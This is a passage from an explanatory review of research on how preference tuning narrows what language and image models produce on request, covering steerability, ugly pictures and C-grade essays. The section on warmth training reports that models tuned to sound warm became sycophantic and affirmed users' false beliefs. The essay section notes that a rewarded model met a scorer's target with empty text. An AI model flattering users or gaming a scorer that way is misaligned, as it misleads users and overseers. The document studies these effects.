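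At each checkpoint they measured three things on the unseen questions:

- The default, which is how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt gave no perspective.
- Steerability. The prompt stated a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and told the model to follow it without exception, whatever it would otherwise prefer. A question counted only if the model followed both sides when told to.
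- Recognition. The model saw a principle and two answers and had to say which answer fitted. Again it had to be right for both sides.

The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. In all three models, the trained side became the default, while steerability and recognition declined. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve runs. The last column gives the effect of a further round of training on recognition questions alone.

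| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability fell quickly, to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The loss was as severe on work and family, which were not in the training data, as on the topics that were. When steering failed, the model gave the trained answer regardless of which side it was prompted to take.

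Those figures come from supervised fine-tuning, so on their own they don't show that raters' preferences contribute to the failure. Dierking and colleagues also ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning with a reward model on Llama 3.1. With DPO, steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. With reinforcement learning, they declined at every β, and faster at higher ones. Stronger tuning therefore made the failure worse on the multiple-choice test. The default also became one-sided when the training preferences were fairly noisy. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions, the default at the highest β was about as one-sided as with unanimous preferences (93% against 92%). When they reversed 45%, it still reached 70%. As the odds formula implies, strong tuning can turn a modest majority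 preference into a nearly universal default.

### Failing to recognise the requested answer

When steering failed, it was usually because the model couldn't comply. On most of those questions, it also failed to recognise the matching answer. Only a smaller set looked like plain refusal.

The recognition training is the most useful part of the study for anyone who wants a model to have a pleasant default that users can override. The researchers took the Llama models that had lost almost all steerability and trained them only to pick the answer that matched a stated principle, not to follow one. Both abilities recovered from near zero to over 90%, while the default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. There were exceptions, including one of the twelve runs, in which the trained side's share of default answers dropped to 35%. The study didn't test images, but by analogy, a model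 might keep flattering light as its default and regain the ability to produce harsh flash if its developers trained it to tell which of two portraits matches an unflattering description.

Dierking and colleagues caution that the recovery does not establish that loss of recognition causes loss of steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may have transferred to the other. With their second dataset, they trained models to answer survey questions as one of two groups would, such as very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. On the political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If steerability depended only on recognition, it should have risen too.

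The multiple-choice format also makes the loss look worse than it would in prose. In a free-text version of the test, the models replied in their own words and an LLM judge placed each reply on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 meant neutrality. When told to take the side that training had opposed, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before training, 4.89 after 1,314 updates and 5.12 at the end. At 1,314 updates, the same models passed the multiple-choice steering test on only 0.7% of questions. So a model that almost never chose the requested option could still argue weakly for the requested view. Essays and reviews are also free text, so the equivalent failure for a novelist who asked for a merciless review would be a somewhat critical one, which is milder than the table suggests but harder for the novelist to notice.

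The free-text results from reinforcement learning complicate the link between steerability and tuning strength. Steerability fell as training went on, but the models tuned with the weakest pressure ended up least steerable, at 4.31 for β = 10 against 5.38 for β = 1,000. In multiple choice, the β = 10 models had also stopped giving much probability to either permitted answer letter. Some of the lost steerability may therefore be general damage from training that has little to do with which side the reward favoured. Each setting was run only once, so nobody knows how much the numbers would vary between runs.

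### How far this applies to style

The training prompts asked only for the perspective the model "would normally take", so the lost steerability is an example of spillover between prompts, which the odds formula cannot predict. The satirist has reason to worry about the same effect.

Whether this happens in a commercial model depends largely on the rest of its training. Dierking and colleagues did not reward their models for following a stated principle, and they say the set-up is not meant to characterise deployed models. Commercial training typically includes many instructions about length, tone and format, which should help protect that kind of steerability. The manager's request for a plain notice is probably similar to many of those instructions, but a request for convincingly mediocre work is probably unlike nearly all of them. If the analogy with the experiment holds, tuning should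 harm the C-grade essay more than the notice, though the experiment did not test this.

The effect could also be stronger or weaker for ugliness than for values. Both answers to the question about the trip are sensible and equally well written, which gives a reward model little basis for preferring either. An ugly portrait consistently has less general appeal than a handsome one, which could push a model further towards the handsome one. But ugliness is also easy to see, so a model may retain the meaning of "ugly" more easily than it retains which answer about a team leader counts as deference to hierarchy.

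Some evidence from released models is consistent with the experiment. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models adapt poorly to information in the prompt, and it treats base models as a very strong baseline. A new training method designed to improve on both usually only matched the base models. The tests mainly give the model examples, such as a few of one person's answers, and have it predict the next one. Base models have an advantage there because they are built to continue patterns. A base model might therefore do well if the teacher pasted in five real C-grade essays, but it would have less of an advantage if the teacher simply asked for one. The released instruction-tuned models have also been through every stage of tuning, so the comparison cannot show how much of the loss came from raters' preferences.

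### Training for warmth

An experiment at the Oxford Internet Institute is closer to the novelist's problem. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) noted that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and asked whether models trained to sound warm would also become less truthful. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer style, and fine-tuned five models on the results, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which call for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and gentle comfort, but also require every factual detail to stay the same.

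The warm models nevertheless made more factual errors. Across questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The gap between the warm models and the originals was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work (2026), published under the same title, includes an example that comes close to softening in the ordinary sense. Most models, when asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, say that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and continue from there.

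Several checks help separate the possible causes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on the knowledge test, so they had not generally lost skill. They refused harmful requests about as often, which makes a change in safety behaviour unlikely to be the explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning as such was not the problem. The cold result suggests that developers can train a model to be blunt with little or no loss of accuracy, which is encouraging for people who want plain answers.

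However, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models by supervised fine-tuning on rewritten answers, not on raters' choices. Their experiment therefore shows that a style can change what a model asserts, but not that preference tuning produces the style. They suggest two explanations for the errors, which the experiment does not distinguish between: warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations models learn from, and raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training.

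The test questions also had checkable answers, whereas whether a manuscript is ready for literary agents is a matter of judgement, so the findings on factual errors may not extend to softened reviews. The researchers do mention early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, which is closer to the novelist's case. But they did not test whether a user could switch the warmth off by asking for bluntness, so their results cover only the models' default behaviour.

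Instructing a model to be warm can also lower its accuracy without any training. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the original models the warmth instructions in a system prompt, the text a company can place before the user's message. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, but when users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

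## Tests of image models asked for ugly, flawed or sad pictures

*Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of the satirist's request. The researchers asked ten image models for blurred, badly lit, drab or gloomy pictures, and compared these with the same models' pictures from ordinary captions. Several of the models are differently tuned versions of one original, so the test also gives some evidence of how tuning affects the results.

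The work is partly an argument, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it in 2026 as a position paper. Guo and colleagues summarise that version in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment* (2026), where they call the problem "reversed alignment", meaning that the system pulls the picture back towards its developer's taste instead of adapting to the user's.

### Ordinary captions made worse

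Guo and colleagues took 300 captions at random from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they drew two to four visual traits, such as lighting, clarity, colour, detail or emotion, from the rating guidelines of an earlier reward model, VisionReward. Those guidelines describe what a bad picture looks like on each trait. Qwen3-VL, a large model that handles both text and images, then rewrote the caption to ask for a picture that was bad on those traits. Each image model made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. It succeeded if Qwen3-VL judged that the second picture fitted the rewritten caption better.

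This standard is easy to meet because the ordinary picture comes from a prompt that never mentioned blur or bad light. A model fails only if the instruction made no difference that the judge could see, or made the fit worse.

The two right-hand columns of the table give scores from the reward model HPSv3. Guo and colleagues gave HPSv3 the original caption in both cases, so the scores measure conventional quality, and a low score for the rough picture fits what the user asked for.

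| Model | Aim of the later tuning | Success | Ordinary picture | Rough picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | starting point for the next two | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | mainly general appeal, plus prompt match | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | following complex prompts | 60% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | its developers' own taste, from a rawer Flux model | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | starting point for the next | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
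| Playground 2.5 | general appeal | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | starting point for the next two | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| – tuned on GenEval | following prompts | 72% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| – tuned on PickScore | general appeal | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | closed Google model | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux did worst, with its picture for the rewritten caption fitting no better than its ordinary one about 64% of the time. Flux Dev, the model it was tuned from, failed 44% of the time. PrefFlux, which other developers tuned from Flux Dev to follow complicated prompts, failed slightly less often than Flux Dev. So extra tuning does not in itself cause the loss, but what the tuning rewards seems to matter. Playground shows a similar drop from SDXL, and both drops are very unlikely to be due to chance.

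The result was different in the third comparison, where Stable Diffusion 3.5 succeeded 71% of the time before tuning on PickScore, a reward model built from users' choices, and 69% after. This difference is not evidence of a real fall (p = 0.57). But although the tuned model still moved in the requested direction, it didn't move as far. Its rough pictures scored 10.7 for conventional quality, against 6.5 for the original model's, and a separate scorer that rates each trait without seeing any prompt also rated them better-looking. A satirist using the tuned model would probably get a portrait that was somewhat uglier than the default but not ugly enough for satire.

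Two of the rival explanations fit these results poorly. A request for flat colours or a soft focus raises no safety question, and Nano Banana's 99% shows that the rewritten captions were clear enough to follow. Lack of skill is harder to rule out, because Flux Dev itself fails so often. Guo and colleagues think Flux Dev had probably already had some tuning for looks. If so, comparing it with DanceFlux measures only the effect of further tuning.

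To check whether the models merely lacked a good starting point, researchers gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea rough pictures made by Nano Banana, along with the rewritten caption, and had them redraw the pictures at half strength. Even with an instruction and an example, both models cleaned the pictures up, and the HPSv3 score rose by 3.1 points with DanceFlux and 2.2 with Flux Krea. Flux models may not have lost the ability to make rough pictures altogether, since prompting methods that push a model away from unwanted qualities did produce them, though only after careful adjustment.

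Nano Banana is the best evidence that a model with attractive defaults can still make ugly pictures on request. Its ordinary pictures scored about as high as Flux Dev's, and its rough ones scored far lower than any other model's. Because the model is closed, nobody outside Google can compare it with an earlier version or say how much preference tuning it had. The open models in the test are fairly old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a satirist would get from a current product.

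### What the reward models rewarded

If raters' preferences cause these failures, the fault should be visible in the reward models. Guo and colleagues gave several reward models the rewritten caption and both pictures, and counted how often the better-fitting picture got the higher score. They ran the same test on CLIP-L and BLIP-L, two older and smaller models that measure how well a picture matches a text and were not trained on people's preferences.

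| Scorer | Training on preferences | Scored the better-fitting picture higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | no | 97% |
| CLIP-L | no | 91% |
| PickScore | yes | 85% |
| HPS | yes | 84% |
| ImageReward | yes | 76% |
| MPS | yes | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. The prompt it was given asked for the rough picture, but it usually scored the clean one higher. The captions can't have been too difficult, since BLIP-L handled them. ImageReward's developers built it on BLIP, so its results and BLIP-L's are close to a before-and-after comparison. ImageReward picked the right picture about 20 percentage points less often than BLIP-L.

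The rough picture is nearly always the right answer in this test, so a scorer that simply rated blurry pictures higher would also have done well. Guo and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which a constant bias of that kind can't raise. BLIP-L reached 0.89, PickScore 0.71 and HPSv3 0.39, where chance is 0.5, so the order is unchanged, although PickScore's result is less impressive.

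PickScore's 85% is an exception to the general claim. GPT-5-Chat, a large general-purpose model that Guo and colleagues used as an outside check, agreed with the judge equally often. Preference training evidently need not produce a scorer that ignores requests for roughness. The reward models' accuracy also fits the generators' results fairly well. Success did not fall significantly after tuning on PickScore, which usually recognised the right picture. The largest fall was in DanceFlux, which was tuned on HPSv2.1, a model that barely beat chance. The odds formula predicts this pattern, because strong tuning does harm only when the reward favours the wrong output. But two cases with different starting models and training methods are weak evidence. DanceFlux's reward also included a CLIP score, a type of measure that did well on this test but evidently did not prevent the fall.

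None of the open generators in the test was trained using HPSv3, so its poor result doesn't explain their failures. That result matters for models that developers are training with HPSv3 now.

### How far to trust the judge

Nearly all of these figures depend on Qwen3-VL, which both wrote the captions and judged which picture fitted them. Guo and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that fit, unlike beauty, is a factual matter. They also compared the judge with 18 people, each of whom rated ten pictures from a set of 40. Agreement was 0.80 on a version of Cohen's kappa that allows for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement. The judge matched the people 92% of the time with ties left out, as in the tests of the reward models, and 85% of the time with ties counted as failures, as in the tests of the generators.

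Even if the judge was wrong about 8% of the pairs and every mistake counted against HPSv3, HPSv3's true accuracy would be only 46%. The 20-point gap between Flux Dev and DanceFlux is also hard to explain by judge error, because the judge would have to have made many more mistakes about one model than the other. But a small gap, such as the two points between Stable Diffusion 3.5 and its PickScore version, is weak evidence of a real difference. BLIP-L's 97% is also a little suspicious. It agreed with the judge more often than people or GPT-5-Chat did, which may mean that BLIP-L and the judge respond to the same superficial cues.

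Forty pictures is a small sample, and Guo and colleagues removed any that might upset the people rating them. The human check therefore provides little evidence of how reliable the judge is on the gloomiest requests.

### Faces that should not be smiling

Blur and bad lighting are technical faults, and a reward model that penalises them might be doing what its developers wanted in nearly every other case. Emotion is a cleaner test because a well-made picture can show a miserable face. Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana to make pictures of happy people and then edit them so that the person looked angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy one only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures for BLIP were 96%, 79% and 95%.

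The happy picture was always the original and the others were edits, so HPSv3 may have scored it higher partly because it had no traces of editing. This is unlikely to fully explain the result, because HPSv2 was right between 64% and 88% of the time on the same kind of edits.

Image generators showed a similar bias, though only DanceFlux showed it strongly. The prompts described neutral things and mentioned the emotion once. On a BLIP-based measure of how well the images conveyed the emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but 0.27 for angry ones, 0.33 for fearful and 0.36 for sad. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for all four. DanceFlux had become better at happiness and worse at the other three emotions, which is hard to attribute to a general loss of skill. Repeating the emotion or describing the face in detail might have made the emotion stronger.

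Guo and colleagues also asked for pictures criticising war by showing its horror. DanceFlux returned a clean scene with a rather warm mood, and HPSv3 gave it 15.0, against 11.9 for Nano Banana's grimmer version, even though HPSv3 had the critical prompt. The gap of 3.1 points is about one standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for Nano Banana's ordinary pictures, and much larger than the gap of 0.5 used in the theory section's worked example. If HPSv3's scores followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a gap of 3.1 would mean odds of about 22 to 1 for the clean scene, but HPSv3 also estimates how uncertain each score is, which softens those odds. Guo and colleagues call the loss of the horror a form of "censorship", though they allow that the developers probably did not intend it. They decline to measure the effect across many pictures because they think a number for how critical a picture is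 would be meaningless, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. As they describe it, DanceFlux's extra training rewarded appeal and prompt match, so its difference from Flux Dev is unlikely to come from a safety rule.

### Whose taste the scores record

Reward models can also give low scores to work that many people admire. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* (1904) a score of 1.73, even with a caption that named its style, while pictures of high conventional quality score around 15. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real paintings with the reward models. The paintings scored well below AI-generated images, and some reward models scored them below images from early generators such as DALL-E mini.

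These paintings are weaker evidence about requests than the rewritten captions are. The reward models learned mostly from generated pictures, so they may give a photographed canvas a low score for reasons unrelated to beauty. Guo and colleagues answer that the reason doesn't matter, because a generator trained on such scores will move away from these styles anyway. They are right that the scores push the generator in that direction, but this doesn't show that it would fail to produce a style that a user asked for by name.

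Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found much the same preferences in an older and very influential scorer, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It rates a picture's beauty from 1 to 10 based on the image alone, without the request, so it comes close to measuring only general appeal. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor could more accurately be called a measure of photorealism.

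They also found that about 60% of the predictor's training pictures and their marks came from an English-language photography contest, and the rest from two much smaller groups of raters, 294 AI enthusiasts and 18 volunteers. The predictor's creator, a German schoolteacher named Christoph Schuhmann, chose how to combine these sources largely by personal taste. Contest voters had judged each photograph against a set theme, such as skyscapes, and photographs on themes like fear tended to get lower marks. Training the predictor on the marks alone discarded the theme. This mistake is directly relevant to requests for unpleasant pictures, because a frightening photograph that did well in a contest about fear could enter the data as a mediocre one.

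This scorer affects image models before preference tuning begins. Stability AI used it to select training pictures for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, and other developers have used it to choose their own training data. An image model may therefore have been trained on too few unattractive pictures even before raters compared its outputs. Similarly, supervised fine-tuning polishes a language model's outputs before preference tuning. In both cases, comparing a model before and after preference tuning will miss part of the effect of people's tastes.

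Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) took more care with their data in *HPSv3*, and some of that care may have disadvantaged the satirist. They collected 1.17 million comparisons between pictures made for the same prompt. Prospective annotators first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, with instructions to consider beauty, fit to the prompt and overall coherence. Except for pairs taken from users' own choices on the image service Midjourney, the training set included only pairs that scored above 95% on a measure of confidence.

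Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5%, against 59.9% in the dataset they built on, so their labels are probably more reliable. But raters are likely to split when one picture fits the prompt and the other looks nicer. In the earlier example, in which 62 raters out of 100 judged by looks and 38 checked the prompt, the filter would drop the pair. The remaining pairs have an easy answer, and in most of them the better-looking picture probably fits the prompt at least as well. Training on those pairs does little to teach a model which picture to prefer when the better-looking one fits the prompt less well.

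The prompts were also skewed toward beauty. Ma and colleagues scored photographs from the internet with an automatic aesthetic predictor, kept the top 10% in each category, and used their captions as prompts. Such captions seldom describe anything ugly. No experiment has retrained HPSv3 without the filters, so how much they contribute to its bias is unknown. PickScore, by contrast, was trained on choices made by users, who presumably knew what they had asked for.

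### Unflattering people

A satirist's portrait needs particular features, such as bad skin, a hooked nose or thin lips, more than it needs blur. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) expected image models to tend not to produce such features. They wrote 1,496 prompts describing men, women and non-binary people with traits that GPT-4 had sorted into positive, negative and neutral, and generated 5,984 pictures with two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. Sixty UK social media users aged 20 to 35 then rated how well 1,200 of the pictures matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 6, with three people rating each picture.

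The results gave the hypothesis only mixed support. Overall, whether a trait was positive or negative made no significant difference to how well the pictures matched their prompts. Pictures of women with negative traits matched best, the opposite of what Dinkar and colleagues had expected. Pictures of men with negative traits scored significantly lower than those of women with negative traits, by about half a point.

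Some individual failures were still clear. Prompts for a woman with narrow lips produced women with fuller ones, and several of the men who should have had deep wrinkles had none. A request for a man with a hooked nose produced no hooked noses and one man with horns, which looks more like confusion than flattery. So a satirist has reason to expect trouble with certain unflattering features, though not with all of them. The study didn't compare tuned and untuned versions of a model, so it doesn't show where the resistance comes from when it occurs.

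Raters put 74% of the people in the pictures between 18 and 34, but most of the prompts didn't specify an age, so an instruction might easily override this default. The more worrying finding for a satirist is that negative traits tended to produce more sexualised pictures than neutral ones did, at least for women and non-binary people. A user who asks for an unattractive person may therefore get a sexualised picture, which is a separate problem from softening.

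Dinkar and colleagues also point to a cause that doesn't involve training, the negative prompt, which is a list of things to keep out of the picture. Many image generators accept one, and guides for users and developers often recommend including "ugly", "deformed" and "disfigured". These lists are mainly meant to prevent extra limbs and mangled hands. If a product adds such a list to every request without showing it, a satirist's request for something "ugly" will conflict with the hidden list. Dinkar and colleagues used no negative prompts in their own tests, so this can't explain their results, but anyone testing a finished product would have to rule it out before blaming preference tuning.

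Some developers explicitly reward attractive faces. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team tuned its image model with three reward models. One measures whether the picture matches the prompt, regardless of its beauty. Another measures aesthetic quality. The third applies to portraits and rewards attractive faces, realistic skin and hair, and correct anatomy. Xu and colleagues give priority to matching the prompt and write that a stunning picture that doesn't match it "is a failed generation".

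Whether match also comes first in training depends on how the three scores combine. For each prompt, the model makes a group of pictures. Training then rescales each reward within the group, to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k(y_i,x)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad \sum_k w_k=1$$

Here R_k is the score from reward model k for picture y_i and prompt x, μ_k and σ_k are its average and standard deviation in the group, and w_k is its weight. Training makes pictures with a positive total A more likely. Suppose half the pictures in a group are ugly, as the satirist asked, and half are handsome, and that the match reward gives every ugly picture one score and every handsome picture a lower one, while the other two rewards do the reverse. After rescaling, each score is +1 or −1, so an ugly picture's total is the weight on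 match minus the weights on the other two. This total is positive only if match has more than half of the total weight.

The rescaling discards the size of the gaps between scores. A picture that fits the prompt perfectly gets no more credit than one that fits only slightly better than its rivals, and a trivial difference in attractiveness can count as much as a gross failure to follow the prompt. Xu and colleagues have a good reason to rescale, which is to stop the reward with the widest range of scores from dominating. They also weight the portrait reward more heavily for portrait prompts, where the satirist least wants it.

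Xu and colleagues report that, on average, images followed prompts more closely and looked better after tuning. On Qwen's own benchmark, the score for following the prompt rose from 57.6 to 59.3, and the score for aesthetics rose from 57.1 to 58.7. But an average over mostly ordinary prompts can rise even if results for a rare kind of prompt get worse, and they report no test of unflattering portraits.

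One of the Qwen team's failed attempts shows that a model can lose some of its range of styles and subjects for reasons unrelated to anyone's taste. Image models normally use guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt. When the team left it out during training, the reward scores rose steadily, but the model lost its ability to produce particular styles and draw well-known people. The team solved the problem by restoring guidance when the model generated its practice pictures. If they had released the earlier version, an outsider could easily have blamed the raters for its narrow style.

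### The dispute over a common standard of beauty

A majority standard is usually defended as a sensible default that users can override. Votes support this defence. In a public contest where users choose between pictures from two unnamed models, tuning for looks raised the rating of Qwen's image model from 1115 to 1193. Under the usual rating formula, the tuned version would win about 61% of votes against the original, so a developer who gave up this tuning would disappoint more users than it pleased.

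Guo and colleagues accept much of this, including that an average human preference exists in a statistical sense, but they object when it replaces what a particular person has asked for. They compare this to a pineapple-sorting machine that throws out every sour one, even when the customer ordered sour ones. Their evidence on this point is good, because every rewritten caption stated what the user wanted. Neither a majority default nor the vote figures justify ignoring that request. The figures record what people choose across all kinds of prompts, and don't show how well the minority who want an ugly picture are served.

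They also make two wider claims that the experiments don't test. They suggest that tuning models to make attractive pictures may help developers' reputation and marketing, and that constantly seeing cheerful, flawless pictures may give people unrealistic ideas about emotional life. Both are possible. They also note that critics once found Fauvist and Expressionist painting ugly, which is a fair warning against treating present taste as final. It is a weaker argument against using present taste as a default, because most users want a picture to use now.

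Taylor and colleagues go further and reject any single number for aesthetic quality, even a better-designed one. They propose that developers measure describable properties, such as photorealism or closeness to a particular visual tradition, and disclose which of these a model favours. That would help the satirist, since "hard flash" and "visible pores" are properties that a scorer could measure without rating them as good or bad. The developer would still have to decide what to draw for someone who asks only for a portrait, and nothing in Guo and colleagues' results counts against making that portrait flattering.

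## Tests of language models asked for mediocre work

When a teacher asks a model for a C-grade essay, researchers can compare the result with real student work, because thousands of students have written C-grade essays and examiners have marked them. There is no such standard for how ugly the satirist's tycoon should look. Most researchers who compare models' mediocre work with students' work want to simulate students, so that new teachers can practise on them and developers can test tutoring software. Both uses require simulated students who make mistakes.

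Language models write far better than students when they aren't asked for mediocre work. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for Estonia's school-leaving exam, and an automated grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points. The same grader gave real students 18.2 on average, and human examiners gave them about 14. These results show only how the model writes by default, and the teacher needs to know what happens when the prompt asks for weaker work.

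### Essays written to a set score

In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) asked models to write essays that deserved particular scores. They used about 13,000 essays that pupils in grades 7 to 10 had written for eight tasks. Human raters had scored each essay overall and on traits such as content, organisation, word choice and conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation). For each test essay, the researchers gave a model the task and the essay's scores, and told it to write an essay that deserved the same scores.

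An automated scorer trained on the human marks then marked the result. The researchers measured how well the requested and awarded scores agreed with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O_ij is the share of essays for which the request was for score i and the scorer gave j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. Because the difference between the scores is squared, a miss by two points counts four times as much as a miss by one. The result is 1 if every essay gets the requested score, and 0 if the model writes equally good essays regardless of the request. The scorer's own agreement with human raters was about 0.71, so small differences between models mean little.

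The researchers tried two kinds of prompt. One described how strong and weak writers differ on each trait. The other quoted the official marking scheme's description of the exact score requested. They ran each kind with and without five real essays and their scores. They also trained two small open Qwen models.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
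| Contrast of strong and weak writers | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.01 | – |
| The same, with five essays | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.04 | – |
| Marking scheme for each score | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.03 | – |
| The same, with five essays | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.15 | – |
| Fine-tuned on real essays | – | – | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Then rewarded for closeness to the target | – | – | 0.62 | 0.67 |

A better prompt more than doubled GPT-5.4's agreement, so unclear requests explain part of the failure. But even with the best prompts, agreement was only 0.58 for Claude and 0.42 for GPT-5.4, although both models had the marking scheme or real essays to work from.

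Do and colleagues conclude that prompting controls the content of a simulated student's writing better than its form. Given the marking scheme and five essays, Claude averaged 0.70 on traits they class as content and 0.46 on traits they class as form, and conventions scored lowest under every prompt. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, because raters had scored most of the form traits only on the argumentative and narrative tasks, and most of the content traits only on shorter tasks about a text that the pupils had read.

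### Training on real student work

Fine-tuning on real essays and their scores raised the agreement of the larger Qwen model from almost nothing to 0.47. Do and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on how close the essay's scores are to the requested ones:

$$R=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(1-\frac{|\hat s_t-s_t|}{\Delta_t}\right)$$

T is the set of traits, s_t is the requested score on trait t, ŝ_t is the score the automated scorer gives, and Δ_t is the difference between the lowest and highest possible scores.

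Suppose the teacher asks for 4 on content, 3 on organisation and 3 on conventions, each on a scale from 1 to 6, so that Δ is 5. An essay that the scorer marks 4, 4 and 5 misses by 0, 1 and 2 points, so it earns 1, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.8. A flawless essay, marked 6 on every trait, earns 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, an average of about 0.47. As in the tuning of Qwen's image model, training favours outputs that beat the average of their group, here the four essays generated for each request.

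This reward ignores general appeal unless the request asks for quality. As expected, training on it brought the essays closer to the request on every trait and all eight tasks. The improvements were also clear on two scorers not used in training, at 0.12 and 0.15 compared with 0.14 on the original scorer, so the model had not merely learned one scorer's quirks. However, all three scorers were trained on the same collection of essays and could share the same errors.

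The trained model also wrote at about the right length without any reward for doing so. Real essays had a median of 167 words. The untrained Qwen model wrote 304, the fine-tuned version 158 and the rewarded version 141. When Do and colleagues made the same request about twelve times, they never got the same essay twice. That is mildly encouraging for a teacher who wants many examples, although differently worded essays can still have similar content.

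Training did not always work better than prompting. On the longest task, which required about 650 words and had only 723 real essays, Claude reached 0.63 with the marking scheme alone, while the better of the two trained models reached 0.37. A teacher who wants long essays on a topic with few marked examples may do better with a good prompt.

### Surface damage

Essays may match a scorer's ratings without being weak in the way that real ones are. Do and colleagues ran a grammar checker and a sentence parser over 247 essays from each source, all written to scores in the bottom third of the range.

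| Feature | Real weak essays | Claude, prompted | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Capitalisation errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 3.45 |

Claude made nearly twenty times as many capitalisation errors as the real writers, or about one every eight words. Its sentences were also short and simple, with half as many clauses, whereas weak writers in the sample tended to string many clauses together. Markers trained on such essays would learn to look for missing capitals and would be poorly prepared for a real script that is correctly capitalised but badly organised.

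These figures come from the prompt that contrasts strong and weak writers without including sample essays, so they don't show Claude's best performance. The prompt's wording may also have caused the damage. For one task, it described weak writers as making "frequent spelling and grammar errors in almost every sentence", and a model that took this literally would make too many errors.

The trained models erred in the opposite direction. When Do and colleagues asked the rewarded model for an essay worth 1 out of 4 on the mood of a memoir, it wrote two correct sentences saying that the author is happy, likes his home and is grateful to his parents. The scorer gave it a 1, but the essay scored low because it was short and empty, so a teacher could not use it to show markers how a struggling writer handles a sentence.

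The reward did not prevent this. During reinforcement learning, the larger Qwen model's agreement on conventions rose from 0.32 to 0.46, but errors in the weak essays became even rarer. The scorer probably based its low conventions scores on other features that accompany poor conventions in real essays, such as brevity.

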